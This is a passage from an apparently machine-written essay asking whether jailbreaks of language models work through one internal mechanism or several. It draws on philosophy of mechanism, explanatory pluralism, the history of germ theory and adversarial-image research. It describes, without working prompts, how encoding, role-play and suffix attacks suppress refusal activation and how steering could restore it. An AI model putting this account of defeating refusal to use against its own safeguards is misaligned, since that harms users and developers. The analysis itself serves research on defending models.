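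In multiple sclerosis, immune cells destroy the insulating sheath around nerve fibres. In the relapsing-remitting form, the body repairs some of the damage and symptoms partly clear up for a time, but this repair never happens in the primary-progressive form. De Canson notes that medicine treats these sometimes as two diseases and sometimes as two forms of one, depending on whether the difference matters to the task. But we can't call multiple sclerosis and heart disease a single disease, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else. We can choose a broader or narrower grouping to suit our interests, but either one has to follow real causal similarities.

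The jailbreak dispute has a factual core of the same sort. Nobody's purposes affect whether an encoding attack lowers activation along the harmfulness direction, whether restoring that activation brings back the refusal, or whether the same repair works against role-play. Researchers who agree on these facts might still disagree about whether to say "one mechanism", but they would make the same predictions. Once they choose a level of detail, the facts determine the answer. For example, if they decide that two failures have the same mechanism when the attacks break the same step, they have to find out by experiment which step each attack breaks.

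De Canson also distinguishes a disease's underlying mechanism from its history. Smoking may give one person lung cancer and another heart disease. These have the same historical cause, but they are different diseases because different processes sustain them. Similarly, if every jailbreak exploits a gap in safety training, then all jailbreaks have a common history, but each gap could still lead to a different failure inside the model.

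Philosophers of memory have a similar dispute about whether remembering and imagining are the same kind of process. *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* suggests that this is probably several disputes, because there are several legitimate ways to sort mental processes and each may give a different answer. It advises both sides to state exactly what they are claiming. For jailbreaks, that would mean specifying the level of detail, the model and the definition of success before counting mechanisms.

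### Broken mechanisms

A successful jailbreak is a failure of refusal, and philosophers disagree about whether failures have mechanisms of their own. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, argues that biologists often use "mechanism" only for something that serves a function, which excludes mechanisms for failures. Myasthenia gravis, for instance, causes paralysis by disrupting receptors in the muscles that are part of the mechanism for contraction. In the functional sense, that mechanism has stopped working, and there is no separate mechanism for paralysis. Craver disagrees. He lets researchers choose which activity of a system to explain, so on his view heart disease and drug addiction can have mechanisms too. Garson accepts that scientists use the word in more than one way and claims only that the functional sense is common and useful.

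In a related debate about medicine, Mauro Nervi argued in 2010 that researchers often do better to treat a pathology as having a distinct mechanism. Moghaddam-Taaheri replied in 2011 that treating it as a normal mechanism that has broken is more practical for therapy and drug design.

This broken-mechanism view fits jailbreaks well. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal has a function by design, which Garson's account allows. Researchers can also watch the mechanism work and fail on the same request in the same model, because the model refuses the request when it is asked plainly, whereas a doctor usually can't compare a patient with a healthy copy.

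The view is less natural from the attacker's side. Garson discusses tumours that become resistant to immune therapy by changing the proteins they produce. He accepts that this is a mechanism, but its function is for the tumour, not the patient. An optimised suffix likewise has a function for the person who ran the search. We could describe its success as an attack mechanism working or as a refusal mechanism breaking, and a developer who wants to repair the model will usually find the second more useful.

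Even if all jailbreaks break the same refusal mechanism, they may break it in different ways. Myasthenia gravis damages the receptors that pick up a neurotransmitter, while botulism stops nerve cells from releasing it. Both diseases weaken muscles by disrupting the same signal, but protecting the receptors would not treat botulism.

### Different early causes, one late effect

Suppose refusal takes three steps. The model registers the request as harmful, this produces a refusal signal, and the signal makes the model begin its answer with a refusal. If all three steps are necessary, an attack can succeed by breaking any one of them.

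This gives some reason to expect several causes. If each attack were equally likely to break any of the three steps, ten unrelated attacks would all break the same one only about once in 20,000 times. Even if one step were so weak that 70% of attacks broke it, the chance that all ten did would be about 3%. That chance would reach one half only if about 93% of attacks broke that step. But real attacks are related, so the case against a single cause is weaker than these figures imply. People copy what works, and a search algorithm may keep finding the same weak point.

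Now suppose an encoding attack breaks the first step, so that the request never registers as harmful. A role-play attack breaks the second, so that the request registers but produces no refusal signal. Researchers look at the model late in its computation, after the second step, and describe its state with four numbers. The first is the refusal signal. The other three are traces left by encoding, role-play and optimised suffixes, one for each attack family. A plain harmful request gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and the model refuses. The attacks shift this state by

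encoding: (−1, 0.8, 0, 0)

role-play: (−1, 0, 0.8, 0).

Both attacks reduce the refusal signal to 0. The dot product of the two shifts is (−1) × (−1) = 1, since every other product is 0. Each shift has length √(1 + 0.64) = √1.64, so their cosine is 1/1.64, or about 0.61. That looks like a sign that the attacks share something. Ball and colleagues measured such cosines between real jailbreak vectors.

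The encoding and role-play attacks break different steps but share a late effect, the loss of the refusal signal, so steering would seem to confirm that they have the same mechanism. The encoding attack leaves the model in the state (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Subtracting the *role-play* shift gives (1, 0.8, −0.8, 0), which returns the refusal signal to 1, and the model refuses again. Subtracting the encoding shift works just as well against role-play.

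If we set the first number in each shift to 0, the shifts become (0, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0), and their cosine is 0. All the similarity came from the refusal signal. The original cosine of 0.61 depended on the size of the traces. With traces of 0.2 it would have been 0.96, and with traces of 2 it would have been 0.2. Every case has two early causes, so we can't infer the number of early causes from the cosine.

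The cosine of 0 doesn't prove that the early causes differ, either. Both attacks might have broken the first step, while the traces merely recorded that one prompt contained a cipher and the other a story. The late state would be exactly the same. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to intervene earlier, for instance by resetting one step's output to the value it has for the plain request:

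| Intervention | Encoding attack (breaks step 1) | Role-play attack (breaks step 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the output of step 1 | Model refuses | Model complies |
| Reset the output of step 2 | Model refuses | Model refuses |
| Subtract either attack's late shift | Model refuses | Model refuses |

Only resetting step 1 distinguishes the two attacks. Resetting step 2 works against both because it supplies the missing refusal signal, whatever caused the loss. We can therefore identify the step an attack disrupted by finding the earliest reset that restores refusal. If both attacks had disrupted step 1, resetting that step would have restored refusal in both columns.

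An attack on the third step would leave the refusal signal at 1 but stop the model from acting on it. If researchers found such a jailbreak, even the claim that all jailbreaks share a late effect on the signal would be false. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models have separate steps for detecting harm and for refusing.

### Looking for one part first

Researchers don't start with a list of a model's steps, so they have to guess where to look. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies life scientists have used to handle this problem. Decomposition divides what a system does into smaller tasks, and localisation assigns those tasks to particular parts. Both are useful rules of thumb, but they can fail.

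Scientists often begin with the simplest version, direct localisation, which makes one part responsible for the whole activity. Bechtel's example is Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal part of the brain. Many researchers took this area to be the location of language in general. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Scientists who divide an activity in this way often go on to find feedback between the parts. A 1991 map of the macaque visual system has 32 regions joined by roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible. Despite these connections, different regions deal with colour, shape and movement.

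According to Bechtel, a major advantage of starting with a simple account is that new evidence can often show clearly what is wrong with it and how to revise it. If a team proposes that every jailbreak works through one direction, for example, it can test that claim on each attack family. If steering along that direction restores refusal against everything except encoding attacks, the team has to give up the claim, but it knows to study encoding attacks next.

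Some systems may not divide up like this at all. Silberstein and Chemero's *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* argues that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both localisation and decomposition, and concludes that philosophers must either stretch the idea of mechanistic explanation or accept that it has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds, less strictly, that a mechanism's parts can be spread out. The refusal direction is spread out in this sense. It may involve thousands of numbers in a layer, so finding it narrows the search to a pattern of activity rather than to a few neurons.

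With jailbreaks, direct localisation can also succeed at one layer and lead a team to stop too soon. In the four-number example, a team that tested only the refusal signal would find that both attacks lowered it and that restoring it stopped both. The signal would pass Craver's test for both attacks, but the team would discover the two early causes only if it repeated the experiment in earlier layers.

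## Explanatory pluralism and what it allows

Explanatory pluralism is the view that some phenomena need more than one explanation, none of which replaces the rest. It seems to favour the several-mechanisms view of jailbreaks, but philosophers use the name for at least three different claims:

- Different cases of a phenomenon have different causes.
- A single case has correct explanations at several levels.
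- Different questions about a case call for different explanations.

Only the claim about different causes conflicts with the single-mechanism view.

### Causes, levels and questions

*Why integrative pluralism?*, by the philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell, uses ants and bees to show how one phenomenon, the division of labour within a colony, can have different causes. Genetic diversity within the colony helps explain it in bees. That explanation often fails for ants because most ant colonies have very little genetic diversity, though researchers have found one ant species with nearly as much as honeybees. We have to study a species before we know which explanation applies. If encoding attacks hide the harm in a request while role-play attacks block the refusal, then jailbreaks also succeed through different causes, and the single-mechanism view is false.

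The claim about levels concerns a single case. *The landscape of integrative pluralism* (Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a protein folding into its working shape, which three sciences describe differently. Physicists model the process with thermodynamics and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe more realistically how parts of the protein attract or repel water, but leave out the other molecules in the cell, which biologists include. Similarly, we might describe one jailbreak as a change in thousands of neurons, as a drop along one direction, or as a failure to detect harm. All three descriptions could be true without there being three mechanisms.

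Biologists often separate questions as well. Paul Sherman distinguished four questions about any animal behaviour: how it evolved, what use it has now, how it develops in the individual, and what mechanism produces it. Questions about jailbreaks differ too. One developer may want to know why a model complied with a certain prompt, and may need to look at activations. Another may want to know why last year's model refused the same prompt, and may need to look at changes in training. Both answers could be true even if every jailbreak worked by the same mechanism.

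Jailbreaks have both a training explanation and an activation explanation, but the two are at different levels, so having both does not imply that jailbreaks have several causal mechanisms.

### Integrating explanations case by case

Mitchell and Dietrich (2006), in *Integration without Unification*, defend a pluralism that allows different causes but still requires scientists to combine their explanations of a particular case. Their main example is evolutionary biology. Panselectionists held that natural selection was the most important mechanism of evolution and tried to explain everything by it. In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most evolutionary change in molecules comes from random drift, in which variants that make little or no difference to survival spread or disappear by chance. Plutynski (2004) explains in *Neutralism* that Kimura did not deny that selection produced eyes and limbs.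 Drift plays a large role in molecular evolution, while selection predominates in the evolution of bodily form.

Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, reports Mitchell and Dietrich's objection that panselectionists could keep their unified picture only by refusing to count phenomena such as drift as needing explanation. A supporter of the single-mechanism view would make the same mistake by denying that jailbreaks that don't fit the mechanism are really jailbreaks. Excluding a case for some other reason is fine, as when Ball and colleagues left out an attack that often made the model just repeat the question.

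Mitchell and Dietrich want biologists working at different levels to take account of one another's findings. Discoveries about how embryos develop, for instance, limit what evolutionary biologists can say about how genetic changes alter bodies. Mitchell and Dietrich also insist that in any given case "only one answer will map onto the actual processes".

Mitchell, a pluralist, separates models from their application. A model describes what one cause would do if nothing interfered, so a model of genetic drift and a model of natural selection don't contradict each other. Disagreement starts when biologists apply them to a particular change and ask which cause produced it, or how much each contributed. Jailbreak researchers can likewise keep both "hides the harm" and "blocks the refusal" as possible mechanisms, but they still have to find out which of these happened for a given prompt on a given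 language model.

Sometimes more than one cause contributes to a jailbreak's success. Mitchell describes cases where we can add the contributions of separate causes, as physicists add gravitational and electromagnetic forces. In other cases the causes interact, and adding them gives the wrong result. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, a cipher alone succeeds on 20, a story alone on 30, and the two together on 90. At most 50 of the requests succeed with one technique alone, so at least 40 successes need the combination. To explain those, we have to say how the cipher and the story work together. Even then, there might be only one internal mechanism, because each technique could partly lower the same activation.

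Mitchell accepts unification in general and counts Darwin's theory as a great success, but she objects to treating fewer explanations as better without saying what they are better *for*. Natural selection can favour having more offspring or keeping more of them alive, and the two often conflict. Of 41 field studies, 23 found a negative relationship between fecundity and survival, and only four found a positive one. Someone who needs to predict how a population will change can't treat the two kinds of selection as one process.

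### Where integration stops helping

In *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration?*, Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) agree that integration is often valuable but argue that scientists should not always aim for it, because it is sometimes undesirable and sometimes impossible.

One of their examples of undesirable integration comes from research on bone fractures. At a middle scale, bone contains a network of tiny struts, and the shape of this network helps explain why people with osteoporosis break bones easily. At a much smaller scale, bone consists of sheets of crystals, collagen and water. Models at that scale give the same density for everyone, so they can't distinguish an old person's bones from a young person's. Adding the smaller-scale detail to the explanation would make it worse.

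Their other example is a disagreement about what explanations are for. Most stem cell researchers do experiments to find the molecules that let these cells renew themselves and turn into other types. A minority build abstract mathematical models of gene networks. The experimenters complain that the modelled networks don't correspond to any real ones, and the modellers complain that the experiments yield no general principles. Deulofeu and Suárez think the two approaches can't be combined unless one group gives up its idea of a good explanation.

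The bone example is more useful for jailbreaks. Activation along some direction might distinguish successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones well even if a neuron-by-neuron description did not. Researchers could then leave individual neurons out of the explanation. The stem cell example mainly shows that scientists disagree about goals, and someone with both goals could still use both kinds of work.

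Deulofeu and Suárez use networks to argue that integration can be impossible. The same mathematical structure appears in things as different as ecosystems and the World Wide Web. In some such systems, they argue, the organisation of the whole determines what happens and the individual parts have no causal role, so there is nothing at the lower level to integrate. They admit that this argument is schematic. It is hard to apply to refusal in language models, because researchers have changed whether several models refuse by removing a single direction. At least some of what happens inside those models therefore has a causal role that experimenters can isolate.

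Mitchell gave her own account in the same journal that year. She argues that every useful model is partial, and that one model often represents what another leaves out. We should therefore expect "islands of local unification" rather than one final theory. She objects to unifying or reducing explanations only when either is assumed to be the one true path to understanding. Her view is fairly close to that of Deulofeu and Suárez, who note that she could accept their examples by saying that scientists needn't integrate when it doesn't help answer their question.

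Mitchell's account doesn't determine how many cases one mechanism can explain. It might cover only encoding attacks, or every jailbreak of a given model. She expects different causes in ants and bees mainly because evolution took different paths in each. That reason is weaker for two jailbreaks of the same model, which act on one network with one training history, than for jailbreaks of different models.

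### When explanations at two levels improve each other

Even when two explanations are compatible, it may not be worth combining them. In *Explanatory pluralism and complementarity*, Marchionni (2008) calls two explanations strongly complementary if integrating them improves each one, and weakly complementary if not. Her subject is social science, where large-scale explanations tend to be broad and small-scale ones deep. Many pluralists had assumed weak complementarity to defend the independence of each level, but Marchionni argues that strong complementarity is more common.

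For jailbreaks, a broad explanation might be that encoded requests often succeed because safety training included few of them. A deep one might be that, in a particular model, encoded requests produce little activation along the harmfulness direction. If both are correct, they are strongly complementary. The deep explanation describes how the gap in training leads to compliance, while the broad one explains why the activation is low and suggests which other models will have the same weakness.

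*Explanatory Pluralism and the (Dis)Unity of Science* (Gijsbers, 2016) argues that we can't merge two explanations, even if both are true, when they imply conflicting answers about what would have happened in other circumstances. In one example, we ask whether a man with depression would have had it if he had been a woman. A neuroscientist finds no relevant difference between male and female brains and answers yes. The man's therapist traces the depression to how his father treated him as the only son, and answers no.

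We could reply that the two experts are imagining different changes. The neuroscientist imagines changing the patient's brain while keeping his life history fixed, and the therapist imagines changing the history. The conflict may disappear once we specify the change, which is much easier to do with a language model than with a patient. Researchers can test whether a model would have refused if they had reset a particular activation to its value for the plain request, whereas asking whether it would have refused "if it had been safer" is as vague as the question about the patient.

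### Carrying pluralism over to language models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply pluralism to research on what happens inside neural networks. They doubt that there is a single right way to divide a network into parts, although researchers in this field often look for one. Their reason is that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and the most useful level depends on what we want to do. They propose judging each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is pluralism about levels and questions, so a supporter of the single-mechanism view can accept it. It also doesn't make every division acceptable, since some will do badly on all three criteria.

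*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers a way to sort explanations. It uses four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The paper applies them to two other phenomena, one of which is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The two explanations of why an encoded request succeeds could go on the axes like this:

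| Axis | Gap in safety training | Low harmfulness activation |
|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | The whole model and its training data | A direction in certain layers |
| Mode of analysis | Comparing models trained on different data | Measuring and changing activations |
| Temporal scope | The period of training | The time taken to process one prompt |
| Scope of generalisation | Any model with a similar gap | One model and one type of prompt |

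The two explanations differ on every axis and don't compete. But explanations at different levels can compete if they predict conflicting results for the same measurement. Suppose another researcher thinks the model recognises encoded requests as harmful but complies because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. This explanation also concerns training, but its simplest form implies that activation along the harmfulness direction stays high. If plain harmful requests score 2 on that direction and harmless ones score 0, a score of 1.9 for the encoded request would favour this explanation, while a score of 0.3 would favour the explanation based on a gap in training.

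Two explanations on the same level may not compete. "Harmfulness activation falls" and "harmfulness activation stays high" are both about activations, but the first could be true of encoding attacks and the second of role-play. They compete only if someone extends one of them to all jailbreaks.

Two separate faults in training might also produce the same internal failure, so finding several causes in training doesn't show that there are several mechanisms inside the model.

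Studying training can help test claims about activations. *Position* (2026) criticises most interpretability research for neglecting how the structures it finds came about. Its examples include induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These heads form at about the time in-context learning improves, which suggested that they cause the improvement. Later work showed that models rely on them less as they memorise each task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also expects a theory of training to help explain how internal mechanisms develop. For encoding attacks, researchers could save copies of a model throughout safety training and check whether the model starts to refuse encoded requests when those requests begin to activate the harmfulness direction. If the model started refusing much earlier, low activation would be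 a doubtful explanation of the jailbreak.

### A new mechanism for every awkward case

Pluralists may be tempted to posit a new mechanism whenever a jailbreak doesn't fit the known ones. If nothing limits this, no experiment could count against the view that jailbreaks succeed through several mechanisms. Mitchell rejects the "anything goes" pluralism associated with Paul Feyerabend, in which all methods and theories are equally acceptable, but she offers no simple procedure for deciding when positing a new cause is justified.

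Suppose a team tests 20 jailbreaks and finds that restoring activation along the harmfulness direction brings back refusal in 17 of them. The team could propose a separate mechanism for each of the three exceptions. This explanation would fit all 20 results, but the same approach would have fitted any other results, and it doesn't predict what the next jailbreak will do.

Now suppose the three exceptions are the only role-play attacks in the set. The team proposes that role-play works by a second mechanism, which blocks refusal after the model has registered the harm. This predicts that new role-play attacks will also succeed despite the restored activation. If attack type made no difference and each jailbreak independently had a 3 in 20 chance of being an exception, five new role-play attacks would all be exceptions only about once in 13,000 times. Five exceptions would therefore be strong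 evidence that role-play differs from the other attacks. If only one of the five is an exception, the team should drop the proposal, because that is about what we would expect by chance.

The team could not identify the second mechanism from the five new attacks. To do that, it needs to find which internal step role-play disrupts and show that repairing that step restores refusal. It should also rule out more ordinary explanations of the exceptions, such as restoring the activation too weakly or in the wrong layer.

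A mechanism may occur in only one known jailbreak, so rejecting every proposal that covers a single case would be too strict. The team can still test such a proposal by varying the prompt. If the proposed mechanism depends on one part of the prompt, removing that part should make the model refuse again, while rewording the rest should make little difference.

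## Earlier searches for a single cause: disease and adversarial images

Scientists have looked for a single cause behind varied failures before. Nineteenth-century doctors looked for single causes of diseases and found them for many infections, but their successors found none for heart disease or most cancers. Since 2014, computer scientists have tried to explain adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them.

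### One cause for each disease

Early in the nineteenth century, doctors mostly defined diseases by their symptoms, and later also by the damage they found in the body. Many things can produce the same symptoms or damage, so the lists of causes were long and untidy. *Universal etiology, multifactorial diseases and the constitutive model of disease classification* (Fuller, 2017) describes how these lists exasperated the physician Jacob Henle, who called for causes that were universal, necessary and sufficient.

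K. Codell Carter traces what followed in *The Rise of Causal Concepts of Disease* (2003). Carter calls the new outlook the etiological standpoint, after etiology, the study of causes. On this view, we best understand and control a disease by finding a natural cause that is present in every case and necessary for the disease to occur. Researchers applied the idea to bacteria, protozoa, viruses and missing nutrients.

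*Causation and models of disease in epidemiology* (Broadbent, 2009) calls this the monocausal model, in which each disease has one cause that is necessary for it and, in certain circumstances, sufficient. *Mono-Causal and Multi-Causal Theories of Disease* (Furman, 2017) points out that nobody thought the germ acted alone. For example, many people who catch the tuberculosis bacterium never develop the active disease.

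The model gave researchers the clear task of finding a microbe that might cause the disease and testing whether it did. Robert Koch identified the microbes that cause cholera, tuberculosis and anthrax. A necessary cause also makes prevention simpler, because removing it prevents every case. According to *From John Snow to omics*, closing a water pump worked against cholera because the disease had a single necessary cause, a bacterium that hardly anyone knew about at the time. Smallpox disappeared after mass vaccination for the same reason, though *Causal models in epidemiology* treats such clear cases as exceptions.

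Heart disease and cancer didn't fit the idea that each disease has a single cause. Smoking contributes to heart attacks, strokes and prostate cancer, but people who have never smoked get all three. Salt is only one of many factors behind high blood pressure, and a cancer probably requires several mutations. In the mid-twentieth century, epidemiologists began to describe such diseases as products of a "web of causation".

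Broadbent argues that this multifactorial model has to be more than a rejection of the monocausal one. The same is true of the view that jailbreaks succeed through several mechanisms. Broadbent prefers a contrastive model, which defines a disease by what causally separates its cases from a comparison group. Jailbreak researchers make a similar comparison when they run the same request with and without a jailbreak.

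### Redrawing the categories

Germ theory succeeded partly because doctors changed how they defined diseases. Before Koch, they identified tuberculosis by its symptoms and by growths in the lungs, which several kinds of infection could produce. Koch redefined it as the disease caused by one bacterium, the tubercle bacillus. This definition made the bacillus a necessary cause and excluded some patients who had tuberculosis under the old one.

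We could do the same with heart disease. Fuller imagines a disease called CAD*, defined as a narrowing of the coronary arteries that results from smoking. Preventing smoking would prevent every case of CAD*, but it would do nothing for people whose arteries narrow for other reasons. If we defined a separate disease for each risk factor, a patient who smoked and was inactive might have two of them, while a patient with no known risk factor would have none. Classifying by cause works much better for infections, because doctors know the germ for most of them and few cases would fall into two categories.

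However, a disease's definition doesn't settle everything about its cause. Fuller thinks medicine defines anthrax as the state of being infected with a particular bacterium, which leaves open how the infection starts. The bacterium could have arisen spontaneously in the body, and germ theorists had to discover that it comes from outside. Good categories help with such discoveries. Smoking causes nearly all cases of small-cell lung cancer, and asbestos causes nearly all cases of pleural mesothelioma, but we can see these patterns only if we first separate these tumours from others in the chest.

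Researchers could redefine "jailbreak" too, so that it covers only prompts that succeed by lowering activation along the harmfulness direction. The single-mechanism view would then be true by definition, but it would cover fewer cases. If 60 of 100 successful attacks worked this way, a repair that restored the activation might stop those 60, but the other 40 would still produce harmful answers even if we no longer called them jailbreaks.

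It would be better to use "jailbreak" only for the outcome, as doctors use "cough" for a symptom, and to add a narrower category such as "harm-hiding jailbreaks". That category would be useful if its members had more in common than the definition, such as a repair that works on all of them. If many attacks both hide the harm and block the refusal, the category would be as untidy as CAD*. Researchers would also have to decide how large a drop in activation counts, whereas Koch didn't have this problem because he could isolate a germ.

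Germ theory offers only limited support for the single-mechanism view, because cholera and tuberculosis turned out to have different causes and nobody found one germ behind all diseases. If attack families are like different infections, the precedent favours one mechanism per family. Infections do share a more general feature, in that nearly all of them begin when a germ enters the body from outside. A comparable claim about jailbreaks would be only that they share a history, such as gaps in safety training.

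A necessary cause can also leave a lot unexplained. After scientists accepted HIV as the cause of AIDS in 1986, many of them neglected social factors. Robert Gallo, who is credited with co-discovering the virus, wrote that "multifactorial is multi-ignorance". Furman argues that malnutrition and other infections help explain why AIDS is so much more common in southern Africa. Furman also thinks the neglect of poverty helped lead South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, to scientists who wrongly denied the virus's role. Even if every jailbreak broke the same internal step, we would still need other factors to explain why some attacks break it far more often than others.

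### The linear explanation of adversarial images

In a well-known example of an adversarial image, a network labels a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change to the picture too small for people to see. Researchers at first suspected that networks were too nonlinear and had overfitted, or learned quirks of their training pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that the networks were too linear.

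A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker increases every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and decreases every value that has a negative weight by ε. With n values and weights of average size m, the score rises by

εmn.

Let ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1. With ten values, the score rises by 0.007. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its score rises by about 2.15, although each value changes by the same amount.

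Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly near any given picture. To test this, they worked out which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error if it were linear, then changed all the pixels in one step. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten digits altered this way.

The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, in which a picture altered to fool one network fools others. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same changes should work on all of them. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A less linear kind of network gave the same wrong label as the deep one in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linearity was a major cause of transfer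 but acknowledged that it didn't explain every mistake.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that the network is linear between a picture and its adversarial version. The path between the two images crossed many of the network's linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption, though the network could still be nearly linear there if its slope changes only slightly from piece to piece. The one-step attack worked anyway, and its success had helped keep the linear explanation popular. A steering vector that works could likewise make a wrong theory of jailbreaks popular.

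### Fragile features and attacks without them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They proposed that pictures contain patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the label. Many of these patterns are non-robust, meaning that a small change can reverse them. Suppose a faint texture scores 0.05 on every cat and −0.05 on every dog. A classifier could sort the pictures perfectly by this texture, but an attacker who can lower the score by 0.1 could make it label every cat a dog.

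Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network put it in a wrong class, using the same wrong class for all pictures of one kind.
2. They relabelled the pictures to match the network's mistakes. If dogs became "cats", for instance, the new training set contained pictures labelled "cat" that people would still see as dogs.
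3. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of its training pictures pointed to the wrong answers, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Another experiment used pictures rebuilt to contain mainly the features used by a network that resists attack. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were also fairly resistant.

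In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied by constructing adversarial images that don't work this way. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes. The new network learned the wrong labels and got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7% when the changes came from the standard attack.

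Nakkiran also produced the problem in the task of telling all-black pictures from all-white ones, which seems to have no fragile features. When 10% of the training labels were wrong and the network trained until it had memorised them, tiny changes fooled it on almost every test picture. The network resisted such changes if training was stopped early.

Nakkiran also objected that every dataset has non-robust features under Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition. If so, the definition allows the kind of spurious unification that Kitcher tried to rule out. The relabelling experiment doesn't have this fault, because it could have failed, and it did fail with Nakkiran's images.

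In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team answered that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial images to useful features. Their paper had allowed for other causes. They also noted that Nakkiran's images, which teach a new network nothing useful, don't transfer between networks either, as their explanation of transfer predicts. Fragile features may therefore be a good explanation for the narrower category of adversarial images that do transfer.

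Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, questions whether useful features must be real features of the things in the picture. Useful features could instead be artefacts, which are neither signal nor random noise. A lens flare in a photograph helps us predict where the light came from, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner wants researchers to classify non-robust features and work out how each type arises. He cites Gabriel Goh's proposal that there are at least two types. Until researchers do this, the term "non-robust features" may group together features with different causes.

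Buckner suggests two tests for artefacts that also apply to jailbreaks. The first is whether very different methods also find the feature. A direction that appears only when researchers subtract average activations is more suspect than one that a sparse autoencoder also finds. The second is to intervene on the feature, as researchers do when they steer a model, to see whether it affects the thing it accompanies. Flickering sunlight in one forest reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, for example, but treating the aura would not have changed the forest.

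### The search in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that researchers still disagree about the cause and propose superposition as a new candidate. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose 20 features each have a cosine of 0.1 with the "cat" direction. Raising each of them by 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the cat reading, even though the cat feature itself hasn't changed.

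Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be a major cause of networks' vulnerability to attack, or even the primary one. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how well the model resisted attack, and changing the model's resistance also changed its superposition. In a larger image network, they tested only the second effect and found that training the network to resist attack changed its superposition. That result fits their hypothesis but doesn't show that superposition made the larger network vulnerable.

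Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements the older explanations. In artificial tasks, they calculated the best attack from the angles between features. The attacks that a search algorithm found had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the calculated one. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

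Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause instead. They estimate that the pictures a standard network confidently classifies as "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of cats vary in only about 20. A set with that many dimensions comes close to every picture, so a small change to any picture can move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, as expected under this hypothesis. But this is a correlation, and the high dimension might itself result from superposition or fragile features.

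*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that dimension matters, but leaves open whether the problem comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. Some of these explanations may describe the same failure at different levels. Nakkiran's result is harder to reconcile with a single cause, because it shows that different adversarial images can have different causes in the same kind of network.

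### From images to jailbreaks

The standard attack produced adversarial images that fitted the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, but Nakkiran deliberately searched for exceptions using a different method and found them. Jailbreak collections may be as selective as the standard attack. Finding a shared mechanism in every known jailbreak would therefore be weaker evidence of a single cause than searching hard for a jailbreak that works without that mechanism and failing to find one.

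An adversarial image looks unchanged to a person, whereas anyone can see that a role-play prompt differs from a plain request. Optimised suffixes are the nearest counterpart to adversarial images in language models, because a search algorithm tunes them in a similar way, so evidence from images is more relevant to suffixes than to persuasion or translation.

An image classifier fails by giving the wrong label, whereas a language model might correctly label a request as harmful and still comply. Jailbreaks are therefore more likely to succeed through several mechanisms than the image research alone would suggest.

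Refusal may be simpler than image classification in another way. A classifier with ten classes must separate 45 pairs of classes, and an attack can exploit the boundary between any pair. Safety training teaches a model one general behaviour, refusing, which could depend on a single signal even when the requests are very different. If it does, jailbreaks might share a mechanism even though adversarial images have no single cause.

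## Theories of how safety training fails

Developers want safety training to make a model refuse every harmful request, however it is worded. Several theories trace jailbreaks to a flaw in this training, and another to the mathematics of the network. Either kind of theory can attribute jailbreaks to a single cause without settling how many mechanisms inside the model are involved.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

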